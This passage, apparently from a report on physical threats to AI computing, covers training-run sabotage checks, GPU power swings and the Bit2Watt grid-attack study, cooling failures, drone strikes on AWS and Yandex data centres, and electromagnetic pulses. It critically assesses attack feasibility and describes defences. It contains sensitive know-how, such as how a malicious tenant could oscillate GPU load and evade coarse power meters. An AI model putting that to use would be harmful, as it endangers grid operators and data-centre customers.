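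Isolation limits how far an intruder can get. Wiz recommends virtual machines, which give each customer a separate operating system, so that someone who escapes from a container stays confined to one customer's part of the server. This doesn't protect a customer who installs a malicious package, because the package is already inside that customer's part. Isolation also depends on people setting it up correctly. Ray's developers made it the user's responsibility, and many users left their clusters open to the internet.

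Offline copies protect against deletion and encryption, because an intruder can't reach a disk that isn't connected. They work less well against slow or silent sabotage. If an intruder has been altering a model for months, the recent copies contain the damage too. The owner then has to work out when the sabotage began and restore a copy from before that date, losing any training done since.

Symantec, which sells security software, advises companies to keep a list of the drivers on every computer and investigate unfamiliar ones. That could expose malware like fast16, but a company would also need to check signatures to catch an altered version of a driver it expects to see.

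Repeating a calculation on a second computer, the check that fast16 was built to defeat, can still work if that computer is independent. A developer could save the state of a training run at many points and repeat a few steps from a random selection of them on an isolated machine with separately built software. If an intruder had tampered with 1% of the stretches between saved points, repeating 300 random stretches in full would include at least one altered stretch about 95% of the time. The comparison would have to allow for rounding differences, so it could miss an alteration of about the same size. It would also miss a harmful step size or damaged training data, because both machines would use the same step size and data.

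## Can a data centre's power supply and cooling be turned against it?

A second, independent computer can expose falsified arithmetic, but both computers need electricity and cooling. AI training already damages power and cooling equipment without any attacker, because thousands of GPUs start and stop work at the same time. Researchers have studied whether a data centre's customer could cause such damage on purpose. They measured parts of such an attack on real hardware, but the most alarming results come from simulations.

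### From the grid to the chip

A large data centre receives electricity at thousands of volts, and its chips use it at about one volt. A wire with resistance $R$ carrying current $I$ loses $I^2R$ as heat. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so engineers keep the voltage high until the electricity is close to the chip. A transformer lowers the supply to about 480 V, power supplies in the racks convert it to direct current at around 48 V, and converters near the chips lower it to 12 V and then 1 V (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026, *From Grid to Chip*). At 1 V, a 1,000 W chip draws 1,000 amperes. Newer designs send 800 V direct current to the racks, which NVIDIA says needs 45% less copper than 415 V alternating current.

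An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the racks. Its batteries take over as soon as the grid voltage dips and last long enough for backup generators to start. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries.

### Why training makes demand swing

GPUs in a training run work in step, pausing after each batch of data to exchange results. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that the exchange needs much less power than the calculation. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw then drops by 80% almost instantly. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 667 W per H100, measured at the grid, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 of them. If a company spreads one training job over several sites, their power draw rises and falls together, according to *Detection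 of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). Answering users' questions causes much smaller swings because the requests arrive at different times.

Power stations can't follow changes this fast. NVIDIA says they can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. The timing of the swings matters as well as their size. Power stations in different regions tend to sway against one another, speeding up and slowing down slightly, in cycles of one to ten seconds. Training steps often take one to ten seconds too. If the two rhythms match, each swing in demand adds to the last, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. This is resonance. In a simple oscillator, its effect compared with a steady push of the same strength is

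$$\frac{1}{2\zeta}$$

where the damping ratio $\zeta$ describes how fast the oscillation dies away once the pushing stops. With a damping ratio of 0.05, resonance multiplies the effect by ten. If the ratio is negative, the oscillation grows by itself until something disconnects or breaks.

### Damage without an attacker

*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg report from August, describes batteries, generators and cooling systems that fail or wear out much sooner than expected. Some batteries that operators installed to absorb swings in power demand needed replacing within months or even weeks, and cranks broke off in small gas engines. One person told Malik that turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had cracked, and a fuel-cell company's chief executive described the same problem at smaller British sites. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did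 not respond to her request for comment.

Malik spoke to more than three dozen people, and nearly all said the strain was evident. She gives no failure rates, and several of the people she names sell equipment that smooths out power, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem. One person involved in financing data centres said some were running only about 80% of the time, but Malik doesn't say how much of the lost time came from power swings.

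Grid disturbances can also make data centres disconnect from the grid. On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches tried several times to bring the line back, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected all of it. Many sites count voltage dips and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment. Sites with this setting stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand, and most of the load stayed off the grid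 for hours.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports that a single line failure caused 2,970 MW of data-centre load to disconnect. The drop in load raised the grid voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, nearly 4%, and its operators took nine minutes to bring the balance of supply and demand back within limits.

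Neither event is known to have stopped AI. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon, points out that such a transfer counts as a success inside the building, because the computers keep running. A brief fault on a power line is therefore a poor way to disable an AI, as long as the generators start. During a long power cut, such as a drone strike or an electromagnetic pulse might cause, keeping the AI running would also depend on how much fuel the site has and whether more can reach it.

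### Bit2Watt

A GPU's power draw depends on the work it does, and a cloud customer chooses that work. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) examines how a malicious customer could exploit this. The attacker rents GPUs as any customer would, then alternates heavy and light work so that the GPUs' power draw oscillates thousands of times a second. The researchers, at Zhejiang University in China, tried this with a purpose-built program and with a pattern hidden in the training of a language model.

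| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can the power draw oscillate? | Measured on six GPU models | 1.5–6 kHz with the special program; 1.2–3 kHz hidden in training, with less control |
| Do GPUs draw steady power when the voltage changes? | Measured on about 100 GPUs | Voltage steps of over 10% changed power by about 1% |
| Does the oscillation reach the grid? | Measured on six GPUs in an 8 kW test system | Power supplies absorbed most of the high frequencies, but the UPS passed on slower distortion |
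| Could 1,000 GPUs disrupt a local grid? | Simulated, 1 MW | 46.8% distortion and growing oscillations |
| Could the failure spread? | Simulated European transmission network | 81% of load lost |

The steady power draw in the second row may sound harmless, but it makes the grid less stable. Power is voltage times current, so a device that always draws power $P$ draws a current of

$$I = \frac{P}{V}$$

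When Ji and colleagues lowered the voltage from 225 V to 195 V, the current had to rise by about 15%. On a weak power line, the extra current lowers the voltage further, which increases the current again. An ordinary heater instead draws less current when the voltage falls, which helps to damp the oscillation.

The inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid can add to the problem. Their control circuits respond strongly to certain frequencies, and the researchers found this effect when they tested an inverter development kit. Inverters lack the heavy spinning machinery that resists sudden changes in conventional power stations, so they rely on their controls to react in time.

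### What 46.8% distortion means

Grid current should follow a smooth wave that repeats 50 or 60 times a second. A load that draws current in sharp bursts adds faster waves, called harmonics. If the main wave has strength $I_1$ and the harmonics have strengths $I_2, I_3$ and so on, the total harmonic distortion is

$$\text{THD} = \frac{\sqrt{I_2^2 + I_3^2 + \cdots}}{I_1}$$

In the simulation, distortion reached 46.8% when solar panels and batteries supplied 90% of the power, and 19.6% when they supplied 10%. The paper cites an international guideline of 13%.

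Harmonics at 46.8% of the main wave raise the total current by only about 10%, because the two combine as squares ($\sqrt{1 + 0.468^2} = 1.10$). In a wire of fixed resistance, that produces about 22% more heat, which could shorten the life of a transformer or a UPS. The paper's introduction instead takes 46.8% to mean that nearly half the current does no useful work, and The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) repeats this. The paper also says that protective relays can switch off the power within about two seconds if the current doubles, which is far more than a 10% rise.

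### Would it work on a real grid?

The simulated attack needs 1,000 GPUs to pulse in perfect unison. In a real data centre they would drift apart by small, random amounts. If these timing errors have a typical size $\sigma$, the combined swing at frequency $f$ shrinks by a factor of

$$e^{-2\pi^2 f^2 \sigma^2}$$

With timing errors of 100 microseconds, a 2 kHz swing falls to about 45% of its full size. Ji and colleagues report a loss of only about 20%, apparently because they count the fall in the peaks but not the rise in the troughs. They suggest that an attacker could compensate with more GPUs, which is plausible at 2 kHz. At 6 kHz, however, the same errors would leave less than a thousandth of the swing, so the attacker would need more than a thousand times as many GPUs.

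The model's load is also too large. In the printed formula, the power draw of the 1,000 GPUs swings by 400 kW, from −150 kW to 250 kW. A negative draw would mean that the GPUs were feeding electricity back into the supply, which they cannot do. The card that the simulation was based on swung by 204 W at 5 kHz, so 1,000 of them would swing by about 200 kW, half of what the formula gives. Unless the formula is a misprint, the simulation exaggerates the attack.

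The local grid looks unusually weak too. The published settings include a 400 V source and a 5 km line, and three-quarters of the load is background use such as household appliances. A real site of this size would normally have its own transformer and take power at a much higher voltage, so its voltage would react less to a change in current. Many data centres buy solar power, but often under contracts with distant solar farms, so these purchases are weak evidence of what supplies the local grid.

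The simulated European blackout starts with a disturbance affecting 2% of the network's load. On a continental grid, that is several gigawatts, far more than an attacker could control with 1,000 GPUs. PJM lost nearly 4% of its load in July 2026 without a blackout, although it had help from neighbouring grids.

The 8 kW test is better evidence of what an attacker might achieve. Capacitors in the computers' power supplies smoothed out most of the fast oscillation, but the rest raised the UPS's internal voltage ripple from 0.45% to 2.82%, above a manufacturer's recommended limit. The UPS then drew a more distorted current from the grid. An attacker with enough GPUs might therefore wear out a data centre's UPS or force it to shut down, which is more believable than a regional blackout. But the test used only six GPUs on one small UPS, so it can't show how a large site would respond, and nobody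 has tried the attack on a working data centre.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses it

To detect an oscillation, a meter has to take more than two readings per cycle, or over 10,000 a second at 5 kHz. Of the tools Ji and colleagues examined, the rack's power meter took one reading a second, NVIDIA's monitoring software about 450, and the server's management controller up to 1,000. If a GPU alternates 5,000 times a second between 150 W and 350 W, a meter that averages over a second will show a steady 250 W.

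The researchers trained a simple program to recognise the attack. It did poorly with ordinary monitoring data, especially when the pattern was hidden in a training run. It did much better with sensors that picked up electromagnetic noise from the power line. Operators could also use a power-quality meter further up the supply, at the UPS, where the distortion was slow enough to measure, though this wouldn't identify the customer responsible.

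The slower swings in power draw from ordinary training are much easier to see, but they also pass through power supplies more easily. An attacker who imitated them would need a very large share of a site's GPUs, and would be hard to tell apart from a customer training a model.

### When the cooling stops

The Rubin rack described earlier needs 227 kW of cooling. If the pumps keep running but nothing removes heat from the water, the temperature rises by

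$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta t} = \frac{P}{mc}$$

where $m$ is the mass of the water and $c$ is its heat capacity, 4.19 kJ per kilogram per degree. With 100 litres per rack, the water warms by about half a degree a second, or 20 degrees in less than 40 seconds. With 1,000 litres, the same rise takes about six minutes. If the pumps stop, the chips have even less time. A GPU producing 960 W on a one-kilogram copper plate would warm by about 2.5 degrees a second. These are rough estimates that ignore the heat absorbed by pipes and other metal parts.

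GPUs have temperature sensors and lower their clock speed as they approach their temperature limit. If that isn't enough, they shut down. This usually prevents permanent damage, but the AI still slows down or stops. In a training run, one overheated rack can hold up thousands of healthy GPUs.

Backup power can make this worse if it keeps the computers running but not the cooling. Many sites connect the computers to the UPS but not the chillers, which draw a great deal of power and stay off until the generators start. NERC noted after the 2024 event that cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage dips. In a review of similar incidents at cryptocurrency mines, PJM (2026) concluded that operators need to better coordinate how cooling equipment behaves during a dip.

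In September 2025, UPS batteries caught fire while workers were moving them at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 systems and stopped the air conditioning, so staff shut down hundreds of undamaged systems to keep them from overheating. Around 700 government systems went offline, and repairs took weeks. A file store used by civil servants was lost for good because it had no copy elsewhere. The site wasn't built for AI, but AI data centres also keep large batteries near computers that can't run without cooling.

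An intruder might be able to stop the cooling over a network, because pumps, chillers and UPS units often have networked controllers. In 2022, CISA and the US Department of Energy warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected UPS units, often through unchanged default passwords. There is no well-documented case of someone shutting down an AI data centre this way. To do lasting damage, an intruder would also have to bypass the chips' own temperature limits, but they could interrupt the service without doing so.

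### What protection costs

Energy storage in each rack can shield the rest of the site from the swings. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that takes an 80% drop within milliseconds and spreads it over tens of seconds. It works whatever program the customer runs, so it would also help against a malicious one. The drawbacks are the price of the hardware and, if it uses batteries, the wear that Malik describes. Several people told her that new data centres have too little of this equipment because their owners are rushing to open.

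Software can smooth the swings by giving idle GPUs pointless calculations to do. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that this completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster. But it wastes electricity. A GPU that draws 700 W for 80% of each step and 100 W for the rest averages 580 W, so keeping it at 700 W throughout uses 21% more. Partial smoothing would waste less.

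NVIDIA's GB200 systems let operators limit how fast the power draw rises, set a minimum level, and delay the drop when work stops. Operators can also cap the maximum. A cap doesn't have to slow work much. On the 100 MW cluster, raising a cautious limit of 960 W per GPU made typical work only 2–3% faster. But a cap alone doesn't prevent swings below it. Customers must not be able to change any of these controls, since an attacker would turn them off.

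To avoid disconnecting from the grid all at once, data centres would have to stay connected during short power dips, which is called ride-through. Savalia says adjusting settings can be enough, but some sites need new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment can't do it. FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit new reliability standards for data centres by the end of 2026. PJM says the first set will not include ride-through rules, which it expects in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM submitted its own ride-through rules in November 2026. Such rules protect the grid more than the AI, because staying connected during a dip exposes the computers to disturbances they would otherwise avoid.

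Putting the cooling and power controls on a separate network would keep out an intruder who had broken into the office computers or a customer's server. The separation slows maintenance, since contractors can no longer log in from anywhere, and one forgotten connection between the networks can still let an intruder in. Thermostats and pump controls that work without a network limit the damage, because they can keep the cooling running when its central controller fails or sends a false command.

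## What happens when drones strike a data centre?

An attack on power or cooling usually leaves the computers intact, and they can restart once someone restores the supply. A drone can also destroy the computers and any data stored only on them. In 2026, drones and missiles damaged data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. Some services recovered within days by moving to other countries, but some data is permanently lost.

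### How Amazon lost two zones in a day

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, rents out computers and storage in 39 regions around the world. As Chan (2026) explains in *Iran’s revenge*, each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. The zones are far enough apart that one accident shouldn't affect two of them, but within 100 km of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. A customer who runs the same program in several zones should be able to lose one without interruption.

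Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli attacks on the afternoon of 1 March when, according to AWS's customer status log (AWS, 2026), objects struck Zone 2 in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building, including its backup generators. About 17 hours after AWS first reported a problem, Zone 3 lost power too. In Bahrain, a drone struck near an AWS building and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires.

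| Zone | March 2026 | Position on 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE Zone 1 | Kept running, with some services impaired | AWS still working on recovery |
| UAE Zone 2 | Lost on 1 March | AWS cannot restore data held only there |
| UAE Zone 3 | Lost on 2 March | AWS still working on recovery |
| Bahrain, first damaged zone | Lost in early March | AWS cannot restore data held only in the Bahrain region |
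| Bahrain, another zone | Kept running until April | As above |

While only Zone 2 was down, AWS's file store, S3, worked normally, and customers who had spread their programs across zones noticed nothing. When Zone 3 also failed, nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region, and S3 often failed to save or read files. The website and command-line tools that customers use to control their machines also stopped working properly, while customers needed them to move out of the region.

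AWS first called the problem a localised power issue and advised customers to use the region's other zones. A little over two hours later it suggested other regions as well, but anyone who had already moved to Zone 3 would have lost service again the next morning. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that AWS took nearly 36 hours to say that drones were responsible. A customer who knew about the drones from the start would have had good reason to leave the country's data centres.

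AWS lists about 140 affected services in the UAE region. They include Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models, and SageMaker, which they use to train and run their own. In mid-November all but five still carried a disruption warning. The list doesn't show how many people used each service, so we can't tell from it how much AI work stopped.

Many customers' services were back online much sooner than the data centres were. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported in early March that the ride-hailing app Careem, the food-delivery app Talabat and several finance companies were working again as services moved to AWS sites in Europe, the US and Asia. EnterpriseAM's own website also went down, and its staff moved it to another region and restored the missing data by hand from their office computers.

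AWS's repair estimates kept getting longer. On the first day it expected to need several hours, on the second at least a day, and at the end of April several months. In September it gave up on recovering part of the data. It promised an update on restoring service in the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Why three zones were not enough

Redundancy works well when failures are independent. Suppose each of three zones has a probability $p$ of a long failure in any given year. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is

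$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If $p$ is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, or once in 3,400 years. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a war in which somebody strikes two zones, the region fails about once a century, however reliable each building is. Three zones within 100 km of each other have different power lines and fire risks, but a war in the region exposes all of them to attack.

Losing a second zone also does more harm to stored files than losing the first. A simple way to protect a file against the loss of one zone is to split it into halves, $A$ and $B$, and store a third piece, $A \oplus B$, which combines them with the XOR operation used in error-correcting memory. Each zone gets one piece. If the zone with $B$ burns down, the computer recovers it from the other two:

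$$A \oplus (A \oplus B) = B$$

This takes only 50% more space than storing the file once. But if two zones are gone, the remaining piece is not enough to rebuild the file. AWS designed S3 to survive the loss of one zone, and the service's behaviour in March is consistent with this storage method. After a software change on 3 March, customers could save new files and read them back, but many older files remained unreadable until AWS could repair the damaged sites. The method may also explain why AWS hasn't given up on files that it spread across the UAE region, since Zone 3 might still come back. AWS has given up on such files in Bahrain. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces AWS's notices, including its admission that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

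Computing capacity runs out in a similar way. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, each of the other two has to do 50% more work, so none of them can normally run at more than two-thirds of its capacity. To survive the loss of two, each zone would have to leave two-thirds of its machines idle, and few customers would want to pay for that. After Zone 2 failed, AWS was already warning of delays in the remaining zones because so many customers wanted machines there.

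A copy in another country doesn't have this weakness. Most Bahrain customers kept their data because they had such a copy or made one in time. In March, AWS began telling them to move, and most did so before the second zone failed in April. AWS did not say how much data the others lost.

### Four Russian data centres in a week

On 8 October a drone set fire to a data centre owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. A strike the next day disabled several modules of a second Yandex site, in Kaluga, and another on the night of 10–11 October shut down a third site, in the Vladimir region. On 14 October drones hit the Balakovo data centre of Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and Yandex's main rival in AI.

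After the Sasovo fire, Yandex said that its main consumer services were working. Its cloud customers had more trouble. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* lists problems at a property site, the Russian Railways website and a bus company that could not sell tickets online. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports that by the third strike the problems had spread to Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia, and that a pizza chain could not take orders even in its own restaurants. It cites a source familiar with Yandex's systems who said that the company could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could threaten its core services. Yandex had five large sites, so it could tolerate more failures than AWS could in the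 UAE, but it could not keep all its services running through three strikes in four days.

IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports that Yandex also reached an agreement with other cloud companies to help its customers transfer their data and services.

Sberbank reported no disruption. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story, quotes commentators who took this to mean that Sberbank protects its sites better. That may be true, but the comparison is unfair to Yandex, which had also reported that its main services were working after the first strike. Sberbank had lost at most one site, and the supercomputer planned for Balakovo had not started work, since Russian state media had reported a 2027 start.

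### Did Ukraine damage Russian AI?

Reuters reported that the Yandex sites housed all three of the company's operating supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models including YandexGPT. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank would say whether the strikes had damaged any supercomputers.

UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays the most detailed account, which comes from T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science outlet. All three supercomputers were out of action indefinitely, and much of the damage came from smoke. Yandex cools its servers by blowing outside air through them, and the air carried in soot that caused short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to six months, and replacing damaged chips could take years.

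Yandex has not confirmed any of this, and UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet reporting another publication's investigation. The account is plausible, though, because a fire can damage electronics well beyond the room that burns. The headline's claim of a setback lasting years is weaker, because it depends on how many chips cleaning can't save, which nobody outside Yandex seems to know. Sberbank estimates that Russian developers are six to nine months behind the leading US and Chinese ones. If cleaning works and takes six months, Yandex would fall about six months further behind. Yandex could lose the supercomputers and still have YandexGPT, if it has a copy of the weights elsewhere.

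These are small machines by current standards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that the largest, Chervonenkis, performs 21,500 trillion high-precision operations a second. The chip it uses, the NVIDIA A100, performs at most 19.5 trillion, so Chervonenkis must have at least 1,100 of them. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 newer chips. An American company could make up for such a loss by using spare capacity or renting other machines.

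Sanctions make that difficult for Yandex. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that trouble buying modern GPUs was the biggest reason for Russia's lag, and that Yandex had the same problem. Mikhail Klimarev, an IT expert, told Reuters that such equipment does reach Russia, but at a high price and by indirect routes, through sellers who aren't afraid of sanctions. Chinese chips are an alternative, but most AI software depends on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and Sberbank's first deputy chief executive considers this dependence an even greater obstacle than the supply of chips. An attack that destroyed chips in Virginia would cost their owner money, but losing the same number in Russia may leave the owner unable to train a large model at all, at least for a while.

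It is less clear that Ukraine was aiming at AI. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes, but he said that Russia kept hitting Ukraine's data centres and that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion". Tom's Hardware reported that Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September. Retaliation would explain the choice of data centres whether or not they held supercomputers, and there is no report of a supercomputer at Kaluga.

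The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* points out that the Sasovo data centre shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian arms industry, and that either could have been the intended target. Three more strikes on data centres within a week make an accident unlikely, but they don't show whether Ukraine wanted to stop AI training, disrupt everyday services or retaliate in kind.

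### A copy needs somewhere to run

An operator can easily copy a model to safety. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model, including the extra numbers that training needs, takes up about a terabyte. A commercial line of 10 gigabits a second can send that to another country in under 15 minutes. An operator who sends out checkpoints regularly would lose little of a training run even if the building burned down.

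Even if the checkpoint is safe, the run needs machines to continue. Suppose a company is training a model on 40,000 GPUs at one site and expects the run to take three months. If it loses the site and has 2,000 similar GPUs elsewhere, the same work would take five years. The checkpoint is of little use until the company finds more hardware. This is the main difference between a training run and a website like EnterpriseAM's, which needs so little computing power that almost any cloud region can host it.

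A company could spread the run over several sites from the beginning. Meta's method of dividing a cluster into replicas would help if the replicas were in different cities, but they would have to exchange results over slower links than those inside a building. The company might also need to pay for sites that are each less efficient than one large one. It has little reason to spread the run out unless there is a real danger of attack.

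Governments and regulators sometimes require banks, hospitals or public bodies to keep certain data inside the country, which can prevent them from storing a backup somewhere safer. When AWS told its Gulf customers to move to the US, Europe or Asia, it also told them to consider such requirements. AWS has three regions in the Middle East, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel, so a customer who had to keep data in Bahrain had no second AWS region to use. Such a customer could keep a copy with another company in the same country, although the war might damage that company's data centre too. An encrypted copy abroad, with the key kept at home, would be safer if the law allowed it.

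Rebuilding is slow even when the data is safe and sanctions don't restrict equipment purchases. AWS can buy almost any equipment it wants, yet its UAE region was still out of order more than eight months after the strikes. AWS had to repair the buildings, power and cooling, and work with the local authorities to keep its staff safe. An ongoing war can also destroy the repairs, as Bahrain's second loss in April might suggest.

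### Air defence, bunkers and dispersal

AWS protects its data centres with guards, fences, cameras and alarms. As Chan observes, these measures keep out intruders, not missiles.

Governments in the affected countries are now considering heavier protection. The UAE had planned a 5 GW AI campus on a single site. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters story, reports that the campus will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final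 plan. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

Dispersal limits what one strike can destroy but leaves more places to defend. At NVIDIA's estimate of 2.5 kW per GPU, a 5 GW campus would hold about two million GPUs. If the UAE divided them equally among ten sites, each would still have 200,000, far more than most companies need for a single training run today, and would remain a tempting target. Several sites within one small country could also be struck, as the AWS zones were. Construction of the first phase, a 1 GW cluster, is expected to continue.

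Air defence has to succeed nearly every time. If it stops 90% of drones independently, there is still a 65% chance that at least one out of ten gets through:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Interceptors also run out, and a government at war may need them for cities and power stations first. Jamming can disrupt a drone that depends on radio or satellite signals, but not one that navigates without them. Strong concrete helps against near misses like the one in Bahrain.

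Burying the computers protects them from most blasts. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that his country is moving digital infrastructure underground. This is more practical for a government's records than for a large AI cluster. A 500 MW site produces about 500 MW of heat, and the equipment that releases it into the air has to stay above ground, as do most of the power lines. A strike on that equipment could therefore still stop the AI, but the owner would be more likely to keep the chips, which may matter most to a country under sanctions.

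Russia has relied partly on legal pressure. A decree in August allows the state to take control of critically important sites whose owners protect them poorly. This gives owners a strong reason to pay for protection, but it doesn't supply any air defences. After the October strikes, the digital ministry said it was talking to the military about protecting data centres. Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that frees it from liability for drone attacks, and said the law already provided for this.

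Russian businesses are also discussing data centres in countries that Moscow considers friendly, The Free Press Journal reports. Distance would protect these sites better than concrete would. But Russian law requires companies to store citizens' personal data on servers in Russia, so sites abroad would suit AI training better than customer accounts. Their owners would also have to trust the host government not to switch them off.

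## What would an electromagnetic pulse do to AI computers?

An electromagnetic pulse can reach computers through their cables, even in an underground hall that protects them from drones. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) from a nuclear explosion could affect computers across a continent at once, while intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) from a strong transmitter near a building could disrupt a few rooms. No public test appears to show what either would do to a modern GPU server, so predictions rely on evidence from older computers, simulations and a few nuclear tests from around 1960.

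### How a pulse gets into a circuit

A changing magnetic field drives a current round any closed loop of metal. If the loop has area $A$ and the field through it is $B$, the voltage has a size of

$$V = A\,\frac{dB}{dt}$$

Engineers usually plan for a HEMP with a peak electric field of 50,000 volts per metre (50 kV/m). Its magnetic field is only about three times as strong as the Earth's, but it appears within roughly five nanoseconds (billionths of a second). This rapid change induces about 3 V in a loop of one square centimetre on a bare circuit board, and AI chips run on about 1 V. The small coils that disturb a single chip from a few millimetres away also work by inducing a voltage with a rapidly changing magnetic field.

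Cables collect much more of the pulse's energy than the computers they connect to. According to *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024), the pulse rarely damages the wires themselves, but they act as antennas and carry a surge into the connected equipment. A server in a metal case may therefore withstand the pulse in the air and still fail from the surge that comes in through its power cord.

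The damage depends on the voltage the pulse induces in the circuit. According to *Standards, Methods and Issues of Destructive High-Power Microwave Testing*, a voltage similar to the circuit's operating voltage may cause only a temporary upset, in which the computer crashes or makes an error. A restart usually fixes it. A much higher voltage can break through the insulation inside a component, and the current that follows can vaporise material, so the owner has to replace the part. Damage from repeated pulses can also add up until a component breaks. An upset during a training run loses the work done since the last checkpoint, while permanent damage may destroy the GPUs.

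### Three pulses from one explosion

A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces three pulses, labelled E1, E2 and E3 in order of arrival. The Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (2022) describes how each one arises. For E1, gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules about 30 km above the ground. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, and their motion sends a burst of radio waves downwards. The burst reaches everything in the explosion's line of sight. For an explosion 400 km up, that area is a circle about 2,200 km in radius, though the field is well below its peak over most of it.

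E2 comes from later gamma rays and resembles the pulse from lightning. E3 occurs because the fireball and the heated air beneath it distort the Earth's magnetic field for several minutes.

| Pulse | Duration | Strength | Main threat to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than a microsecond | Up to 50 kV/m | Servers, network equipment, and the electronics that control power and cooling |
| E2 | From a microsecond to a second at most | Similar to lightning | Equipment whose surge protection E1 has already destroyed |
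| E3 | Seconds to minutes | 50–85 volts per kilometre | The power grid, especially large transformers |

The E1 figure is a test benchmark that the US Department of Energy adopted in 2021. The department warned that its benchmarks might be twice as high as the threat it expected, because the models are uncertain.

A field of 50 V/km is a millionth as strong as one of 50 kV/m and does nothing to a server directly, but along a 200 km power line it adds up to 10,000 V. If the line, its transformers and the ground have a combined resistance of 10 ohms, a current of 1,000 A flows through them. This current changes so slowly that it saturates the steel core of a transformer designed for alternating current, which means the core can't be magnetized any further. The transformer then heats up, distorts the supply and pulls down the grid's voltage.

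### What gets through a shield

A closed metal box keeps most of a pulse out. Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), and $S$ decibels reduce the field to

$$E_{\text{inside}} = \frac{E_{\text{outside}}}{10^{S/20}}$$

Shielding of 30 dB reduces a 50,000 V/m field by a factor of about 32, to roughly 1,600 V/m, and 80 dB reduces it by a factor of 10,000, to 5 V/m. According to the IEEE, an engineers' association, international standards count an environment above 100 V/m as high-power. The field left by 30 dB of shielding is 16 times that level, although a server's metal case would reduce it further.

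The same arithmetic applies to surges in cables inside the shield. In 2019 the National Coordinating Center for Communications published its *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines*, which include a simulated explosion 400 km above the United States. In a building that provides 10 dB of shielding, a 30-metre Ethernet cable picks up as much as 37 A. The model assumes that 5 A disrupts the connected equipment and 10 A damages it. With 30 dB of shielding, the current would fall to 3.7 A, too low to do either. The guidelines also include a lower explosion that produces 88 A over a smaller area. Shielding of 30 dB would cut that to about 9 A, enough to disrupt equipment but not to damage it.

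A data centre is hard to shield with a metal box because it needs so many openings. Every power cable needs a filter where it enters. Luzetsky (2025), in *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure*, warns that ordinary surge protectors can't react within nanoseconds. Air and cooling water can enter through narrow metal tubes, which block radio waves too long to fit inside them. Network connections are easier to protect because an optical fibre with no metal in it can't carry a surge.

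### What happened to real equipment

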